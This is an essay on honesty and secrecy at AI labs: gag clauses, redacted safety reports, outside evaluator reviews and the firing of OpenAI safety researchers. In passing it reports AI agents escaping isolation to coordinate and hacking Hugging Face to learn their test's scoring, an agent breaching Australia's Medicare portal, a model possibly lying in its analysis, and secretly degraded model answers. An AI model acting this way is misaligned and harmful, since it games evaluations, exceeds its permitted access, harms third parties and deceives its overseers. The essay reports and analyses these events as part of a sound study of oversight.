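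### Can someone under a secret clause be meta-honest?

Suppose the researcher leaves her lab, signs an agreement like OpenAI's and goes to work for an outside evaluator. A journalist asks whether she has signed anything that stops her from criticising her old employer. If she says no, she is lying to protect the lab's reputation and her own equity, which an unusually honest person wouldn't do.

She can honestly say, "I don't discuss my contracts," but canaries encourage people with nothing to hide to say so. As more of her former colleagues announce that they are free to speak, her refusal reveals more, and a hostile lawyer might call it an indirect disclosure.

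The meta-level question is easier. If the journalist asks whether she would lie about an agreement she wasn't allowed to mention, she can say that she would decline to discuss it but wouldn't lie. She can say this truthfully whether or not she has signed one, so a secret clause doesn't force her to lie about when she would lie.

Her difficulty comes when nobody asks. Suppose she reviews her old lab's safety tests and publishes a favourable report. She knows readers will assume she could have published an unfavourable one, and that they may be wrong. Even if every sentence in the report is true, she will have misled them about how much her approval is worth, and she fails the Onion Test too.

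Someone under a secret clause can therefore be meta-honest if she keeps away from the subject, but not if she publicly assesses the company she has promised not to criticise. The researcher could ask the lab to release her, which worked for Nanda. If the lab refuses, she can stay out of any work that concerns it. That will give away her secret unless other people do the same, so her new employer should have a rule that nobody assesses a lab they used to work for. The employer could also ask every new evaluator to confirm in writing that no agreement prevents them from criticising an AI company.

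She could break the agreement and tell everyone. That might be right if she had found a serious danger, but she would lose some of the trust that Barnes was trying to keep. Labs show evaluators confidential evidence because they expect evaluators to honour the agreements they sign.

She could have dealt with this much more easily before signing. She could have asked the lab to let her disclose the clause, even if the payment stayed confidential. The startup founder thought a company would consider this a very minor request. Then, when the journalist called, she could have told him that she had agreed not to criticise the lab and that he should ask somebody else.

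## Can an AI lab withhold safety findings and still be believed?

A lab can show readers where it has left something out of a safety report, much as a former employee can warn a journalist that she isn't free to criticise her old lab. Readers will then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

### Four ways to leave something out

Suppose the researcher's lab finally runs the six-week virus test. The model can guide an untrained person through some of the steps, but the lab concludes that the risk is low because its filters block such requests. It doesn't want to publish the steps.

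A lab could publish the report with one paragraph blacked out and a note saying, "We removed a list of steps because it could help someone make a virus." This makes the paragraph what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because readers know where the gap is, roughly how long it is and what sort of thing it contains. They can judge whether the reason makes sense and ask an outsider who has seen the paragraph whether it supports the conclusion.

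A lab could print one sentence at the front of a report saying that it has left out some details for security reasons. Readers then can't tell which paragraphs are incomplete. Every lab could truthfully print this sentence in every report, so it doesn't help readers distinguish a lab that removed a list of steps from one that removed its worst result.

If the lab leaves the test out of its report without saying so, most readers will assume that the test found nothing, and the report will fail the Onion Test.

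The lab could also publish everything three months after it releases the model. The report would be complete and accurate, but too late to help anyone who had to decide about the model before then. Until the report appears, readers are in the same position as if the lab had decided never to publish.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to show that they have withheld something and explain why. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

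This duty covers only what a developer removes from a document, so a developer that includes less in the report from the start has nothing to mark. Another part of the law partly fills this gap by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A report that discussed every risk except the worst one might break that rule.

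Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models. They publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This protects secrets well, and at least one outsider sees the whole report. But someone who reads only the summary has to trust both the company that wrote it and the officials who read the original.

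### What Anthropic's reviewers saw

Anthropic has gone beyond these rules by letting METR read some of the text it had redacted. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own might contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2025) read drafts with and without the redactions and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk was very low and welcomed the chance to see what Anthropic was removing.

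METR and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) described the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, but readers knew that someone outside the company had seen them. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

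Anthropic has since begun to publish broader Risk Reports every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the reports aim to be fully candid about the overall risk, though the company promised only to work towards regular outside review. The first report, in February 2026, contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but a report without redactions isn't necessarily complete. This one relied on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

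In the same review process, METR (2026) found a problem unrelated to secrecy. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about whether the model could automate research. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

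In the public version of the August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

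The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company was fairly sure, which it wasn't. Even a reader who noticed that Anthropic had removed something would have had no reason to think that it weakened the remaining sentence. The difference in confidence mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

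The report was also a month out of date when it appeared. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it covered events only up to 15 July. That delay is short for a company report, but it matters more when the subject is how fast the company is speeding up.

Anthropic leaves some embarrassing information unredacted. It disclosed in a risk report that it had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also said that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the chats they read. A company that wanted only to look good would have left out the embarrassing details, so their inclusion is some reason to believe the rest of what Anthropic says.

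### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The hardest test of this arrangement came on 5 November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR had studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, with access to staff, internal training metrics and scores for unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But the report opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

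The notice is a good model for others. METR had agreed beforehand that it could reveal whether Anthropic used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It quoted Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

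Readers could check some of the findings better than others. METR was able to publish an analysis of benchmark scores, which had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, or anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable assumptions. METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it, so the secret evidence hadn't made it much more certain than the public evidence would make anyone else. But METR also estimated that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, and readers have to take more of that estimate on trust because they can't see some of the evidence METR used to rule out other explanations.

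Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying the information was commercially sensitive and rival labs could use it to speed up their research. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

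Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a lab speeds up its research could help others do the same, and Anthropic thinks the industry should slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. They could judge this better if METR had said which passages it would itself have removed for the public's sake.

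Caveats also tend to disappear when few people can see the evidence behind them. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim covered only well-specified tasks, and part of its team didn't share it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate an incident involving its models. In July 2026, during a test of how well the models could exploit software flaws, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

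METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. These notes appear at the relevant places in the text. For instance, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest in curly brackets. Another note marks where OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

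The agreed scope limited the investigation far more than the redactions did. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The investigators didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company had investigated it well. They also didn't cover the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

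OpenAI had disclosed these other events itself at a security conference on 5 August, and on the day METR's report came out it published a 37-page report of its own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But METR hadn't seen that report beforehand and didn't check its claims. A hurried reader could see "independent investigation" and "nothing important redacted" and assume that outsiders had confirmed OpenAI's whole account, when they had confirmed only a fairly small part of it.

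A simpler form of notice followed METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. When a reader asked about the redactions, Sato, a METR employee, listed them: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them had affected the conclusions or tone. A list like this takes a few lines and would be better in the report than in a comment underneath.

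### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks.

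The companies worried that evaluators working inside a lab might take trade secrets to a rival, so the negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two labs at once. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who knows only one lab can't tell whether its precautions are unusually weak.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some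 evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic's reply didn't describe every agreement then in force. A week later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. All three were at METR, which had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work under older terms and expected future terms to differ.

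On 15 October, Anthropic gave METR staff access to its systems comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the new terms let six evaluators publish their conclusions without a veto. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the company could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, as in the November assessment, where METR published its main conclusions freely but most of the best evidence for them stayed secret.

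This makes "without editorial control" a weaker promise than it sounds. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Research speed is one example, because the facts that show how soon AI might improve itself also show competitors how to catch up. If a lab has the last word on what counts as a trade secret, it can weaken an unwelcome conclusion by removing the evidence for it, even if it leaves the conclusion itself unchanged.

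### When the people affected hear late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

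None of the usual reasons for redaction justifies a delay like this. OpenAI could have told the government privately, without publishing anything that would help a hacker or a competitor. The people who run the portal could then have checked what the agent had reached and closed the hole before anyone else found it. It matters when OpenAI found out, because it couldn't have reported the breach before noticing it. But each week it waited after that left the government unknowingly exposed to a danger that OpenAI understood.

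The American deadlines might not have helped. SB 53 mostly limits critical safety incidents to those involving death, injury or a materialised catastrophic risk, so a break-in with minor effects probably wouldn't count. Even if it did, the law requires a report to California rather than to the victim. A lab that wants people to believe its safety reports could promise that, within a fixed number of days, it will notify anyone its agents have harmed, however small the harm. Without that promise, a government can't treat the lab's silence as evidence that it wasn't harmed.

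Labs can withhold help as well as information, and limits on Claude's help with machine-learning research caused a dispute in June 2026. Suppose an outside scientist asks a model to fix a training method. If the model refuses openly, she can use another tool. But if its developer has secretly set it to give poorer answers on this subject, she may conclude that the method doesn't work and tell others so. The developer may have good reasons for the limit, but they rarely require her to mistake a restricted answer for the model's best attempt.

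### What a reviewer can vouch for

Anthropic argues for outside reviewers in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, but it can show that material to evaluators, who then tell the public what they concluded.

How much this helps depends on how often the reviewer would miss or excuse a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the redacted evidence undermines the lab's conclusion. A reviewer who has seen it writes that it doesn't. If she would fail to object one time in ten when the evidence really was damaging, and would never object otherwise, the chance that it undermines the conclusion falls to:

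(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

If she would fail to object half the time, it falls only to 11%.

If a lab commissions only one review, its power to veto publication doesn't change these figures, because a favourable review would have appeared anyway. The veto hides unfavourable reviews from the reader. But suppose the lab quietly commissioned ten reviews and published only a favourable one. If the evidence is damaging, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent reviewers fails to object, so the published review lowers the reader's probability that the evidence is damaging only from 20% to 14%. Readers therefore need to know how many reviews a lab has started as well as what the published ones concluded.

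Any of the four companies in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could have left silently before approving its non-public information for publication. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Letting companies leave quietly may have persuaded some to join, but a later study could at least publish the list of participants on the first day.

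Money is the most familiar reason for a reviewer to go easy on a lab. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. According to a headline that Stan links to, Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that evaluation shouldn't work that way. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it.

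METR depends on the labs even when they don't pay it, because it can't do this work unless they give it access. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, the investigators admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They said this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Few auditors are this frank, and the admission makes the report more believable, but its tone is probably still a little milder than the facts warrant.

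A reviewer also sees only what the lab provides. For the first part of the Hugging Face investigation, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also made unavailable to its own researchers. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

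The investigators could vouch that they had seen a large and fairly complete set of records and that the attack happened much as they described, but they couldn't vouch for anything that OpenAI didn't record or that the agents had erased.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks reviewers should therefore ask for as little trust as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that outside scientists will usually have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other people can tell which are competent, and a lab will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. She thought a careful reader could interpret the Hugging Face report about as well as she could, but this wasn't true of the November assessment of Anthropic.

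Some evidence will have to stay secret, but rarely forever. Instructions for making a virus will be dangerous for decades, but the details of how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 may be worth little to competitors by 2029. California already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published reports for five years. A lab could set a release date for each passage it redacts for commercial reasons, and let the reviewer object if the date seemed too distant. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer until then, but she would know that they could eventually check her work.

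## When lab employees speak publicly, whom do they speak for?

Outsiders who can't see a lab's redacted evidence can still read what its staff post on social media. Suppose the researcher, still working at her lab, writes, "I'm more worried about the next two years than I have ever been." Thousands of people share the post, though they would have ignored the same sentence from someone with no connection to AI. They assume that she knows things they don't, and that a leading lab wouldn't employ her if her judgment were poor.

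When a lab employee posts that she is worried, readers can't tell what her worry is based on. She may have seen an alarming test last week, or she may have read the same newspapers as everyone else. If it was the test, her contract probably forbids her to describe it, so she can't explain her alarm. Her shares in the lab may be worth more than her house, and the manager who decides on her next project will probably read the post too.

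It isn't clear which way the shares would bias her. They might lead her to play down the danger, in which case a warning from her deserves extra weight. But according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, sceptics think AI companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. If the sceptics are right, a frightening post could raise the value of her shares.

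### What a disclaimer tells the reader

A lab employee could say that she is speaking in a personal capacity. Readers would then know that her employer hasn't adopted her opinion, and that a journalist shouldn't report it as the lab's. They still wouldn't know whether she was drawing on confidential information, what financial interests she had, or whether she had promised not to criticise the company. They also wouldn't know how freely she could speak, since a lab could allow its staff to express only favourable personal opinions about it.

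The disclaimer doesn't remove the prestige of her job, and she probably doesn't want it to. That is reasonable if she is writing about something she works on. It would be more misleading if she designed the lab's data centres and let readers think her warning about engineered viruses came from the people who test for them.

In practice, labs let their best-known researchers say a great deal publicly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, calls the companies' policies "largely freewheeling". Researchers boast about their own work on X, insult rival companies and give their views on the AI race. Curi attributes much of their influence to scarcity, since the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and their employers badly want to keep them. An employee who is easier to replace may officially have the same permission but be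 much more nervous about using it.

These opinions can also become company policy. After some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Staff say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate, but told Curi that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Policymakers in Washington complained to her that AI companies keep changing their minds about regulation, so they have a practical reason to wonder whether a researcher's post is one person's opinion or an early sign of the company's next position.

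### A statement with 1,171 signatures

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI progress, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

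The website shows the signers' employers and often their job titles. It also carries 76 comments, with a note that the commenters wrote in a personal capacity and don't necessarily represent their companies. It is easy to accept that a junior engineer speaks only personally, but the signers include Dario Amodei, listed as chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Amodei can decide much of what Anthropic does, so if the company later lobbied against these tools, he couldn't fairly reply that he had signed only as a private citizen.

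An employee whose chief executive has signed the statement risks very little by adding her name, and may even feel expected to. Her signature would have been stronger evidence of conviction if her bosses had opposed the statement. We can't infer much from a missing name either, because some people disagreed and others presumably never saw the statement or don't sign petitions.

The list of signers is better evidence about what the companies think. The signers wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They include senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who are in a position to know what their companies believe. But the signatures add nothing that an outsider could use to check whether the companies are right.

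In their comments, three employees gave rather different reasons for supporting the same request. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" and thought that survival depended on slowing it. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, saw an American-backed effort as vital to the liberties of the free world. Readers will learn more about an employee's views from two sentences of her own than from her signature on a text someone else wrote.

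### Coxon's resignation

Resigning is usually a bigger sacrifice than signing. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

The next day he gave an interview to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that none of his equity would have vested until he had been there for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. This is fairly good evidence that his warning wasn't a marketing stunt, because someone who wanted to profit from one would have waited two more months. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest in how people see the industry.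 But giving up the Anthropic shares is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, though much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that in the future a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Many readers of his posts must have assumed he had already seen this happen. The posts and the interview don't contradict each other, since he could think it irresponsible to race at all, however carefully Anthropic had followed its own rules so far. But someone who had read only the posts might well be surprised by the interview, so the posts do badly on the Onion Test. He did correct the impression within a day, even though the correction made his story less dramatic, and that makes the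 rest of his account easier to believe.

Other people also exaggerated what he knew. Fortune's headline described a researcher alarmed by "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". The article made clear that the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the headline overstated his time at Anthropic by more than two years.

Coxon's most startling claim was that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Their agreement is some evidence for his claim, because they still had jobs to lose, but it doesn't show how common the belief is. A colleague who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain by arguing with him in front of 100 million people. An anonymous survey asking staff to estimate the probability of catastrophe would be a better test of what they believe than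 any number of replies on X.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and multiple violations, and didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said it had carried out a "thorough investigation", CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI did not say publicly what each person had done.

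The researchers had published their own account the day before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each of them also posted separately on X. The reasons they say they were given differ a good deal:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
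| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working with executives and board members on an agreement between companies, and kept his managers informed |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him his reason orally, not in writing. Balesni's reason comes from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. His project was to get companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

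The three also answered accusations that OpenAI hadn't made in public. They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about a supposedly harder-to-monitor design, and said the article had damaged their work. They had heard a rumour about a memo to the board, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. They denied telling the press that OpenAI had fired them.

Both sides used wording that leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. That could be literally true if the firings were about what Korbak told METR in private. The researchers wrote that they didn't "believe" they had gone outside the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak had made "every effort" to act within OpenAI's policies. Someone could sincerely write both things after breaking a rule.

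The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since OpenAI may have had rules about sensitive information that the three broke, even though their managers had been happy with the same behaviour a month earlier. Wang's case is hard to fit to either account. She says it had nothing to do with outside organisations, which counts a little against the theory that OpenAI was punishing people for talking to evaluators. Outsiders don't know whether she did more than open one email by mistake and report it, but if that was all, dismissal seems very harsh.

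Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, point to the timing of the firings. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Two days before the firings, Brockman had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch thinks OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for sharing it. The worry is fair, but the contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because a company can give evaluators access and still insist on deciding what they see.

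OpenAI could settle part of the dispute without revealing any secrets by publishing the rule each person broke and when it wrote that rule. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals for legal reasons or to protect privacy, but these three people have already described theirs in public. If OpenAI still thought publication unwise, it could at least show the rules to the bodies that received the letter.

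### What may a researcher tell an evaluator?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Whoever was right about the dismissals, this leaves a difficult question about honesty. An employee has promised to keep her employer's secrets, and her employer then asks her to help an outside investigator, but nobody writes down how far the request changes her promise.

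Suppose the researcher has this job, and the evaluator asks whether the lab changed its training methods after an incident. Her contract says that training methods are confidential, but her manager has told her to be helpful. She may break her promise if she answers fully, and she would be lying if she said she didn't know. She might describe only the changes to the monitoring system and leave out the training, but the evaluator will take this as a complete answer, because the lab invited him to find out what happened and sent her to tell him.

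She would do better to say, "There may be more to tell you, but I have to check whether I can." She can then write to somebody with authority to ask, and keep the reply. If the reply is no, she tells the evaluator that the lab has refused. He won't get the information, but he can mention in his report that it is missing. She will also have a record if the lab later accuses her of saying too much.

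This is slow. The three researchers thought they needed close communication to build trust with the investigators, and nobody can hold a useful conversation while waiting for forty emails. The lab should settle most questions beforehand. It could list what a contact may always discuss, what needs approval, and who will answer by the end of the day. It should give the evaluator the same list, so that he knows how to interpret the contact's silences.

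Unclear rules also affect the other staff. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab is hiding a serious problem, and that five of the people he interviews would know about it if so. If each of them would independently mention it half the time, hearing nothing from any of them should lower his estimate to below 1%. But if they have just seen colleagues lose their jobs, and each would mention it only one time in ten, hearing nothing should lower his estimate only to about 13%. A lab with nothing to hide would also be worse off, because its employees' silence would be less reassuring.

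Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that communications about the firings have made their former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to speak. The three are hardly neutral, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured how frightened its staff are. The three also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if they are wrong about the fear.

OpenAI published some rules six weeks later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that people from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside. The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept METR, but the access is narrower than Altman had promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers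 worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but agreed that the arrangement didn't meet Altman's commitment. No public evidence shows that the firings caused these limits, and labs and evaluators were already arguing about access before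 OpenAI announced them.

The rule about the approved list is clear, but an employee who isn't on it and wants to warn Apollo about her own manager has to expect that OpenAI will find out. So if no such employee comes forward, Apollo should treat this as almost no evidence that all is well. Readers can allow for this too, because OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential. They do for an organisation roughly what meta-honesty does for a person, since they let readers learn when not to rely on its silence.

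### Lifetime clauses at Google DeepMind

Written company rules can cause trouble too. On 3 November *The Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind staff in Britain wanted the company to remove contract terms that forbid them from ever criticising it. The newspaper had examined one contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Many DeepMind staff accepted the terms as a condition of being hired, whereas OpenAI had presented its clauses to people who were leaving (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

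The dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October because she disagreed with Google's military work. She told the BBC she had decided to ignore the clause. Other British employees then read their own contracts and found similar terms, and dozens joined an internal discussion. One employee told the *Post* that the public deserves to know about possible harms and often hears of them only when staff speak out.

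Google answered that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, a spokesperson confirmed that new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment and said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google also has internal channels for raising concerns. The staff want Google to change the old contracts, but it hasn't. An anonymous employee said that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

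The company may have used standard wording for years without thinking about it. But if it never intends to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by releasing everyone in writing, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff. A verbal assurance from an executive is less useful to someone deciding whether to risk a lawsuit. The new contracts also seem to leave the ban in place for current employees.

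Some people at DeepMind do criticise the company publicly. When Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI, the DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner wrote on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this." Fortune (2026) reported that several employees had criticised the deal publicly. Turner may not have had the same contract as the British staff, so his post doesn't show that the clause is harmless. Outsiders can learn something from what employees criticise, but should be slow to conclude that they approve of everything else.

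### Letting staff correct the company

Everyone who spoke up in these cases did so under their own name or through a reporter. Employees would be safer if they could anonymously attach caveats to statements the company has marked. Paul Christiano proposed this scheme in *Honest organizations* (2018), and Beth Barnes of METR favoured it.

Suppose the researcher's lab publishes a marked statement: "Every model we have released passed our virus test." An employee could add, "We made the test easier in May." She wouldn't have to resign or find a journalist, and readers would see her correction beside the claim.

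A marked statement without caveats should reassure a reader more when more people know the truth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the statement is misleading, and that if it is, five employees know and each independently has a 30% chance of saying so. The chance that all five would keep quiet about a misleading statement is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the lack of caveats should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 4%. If only one employee knows, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

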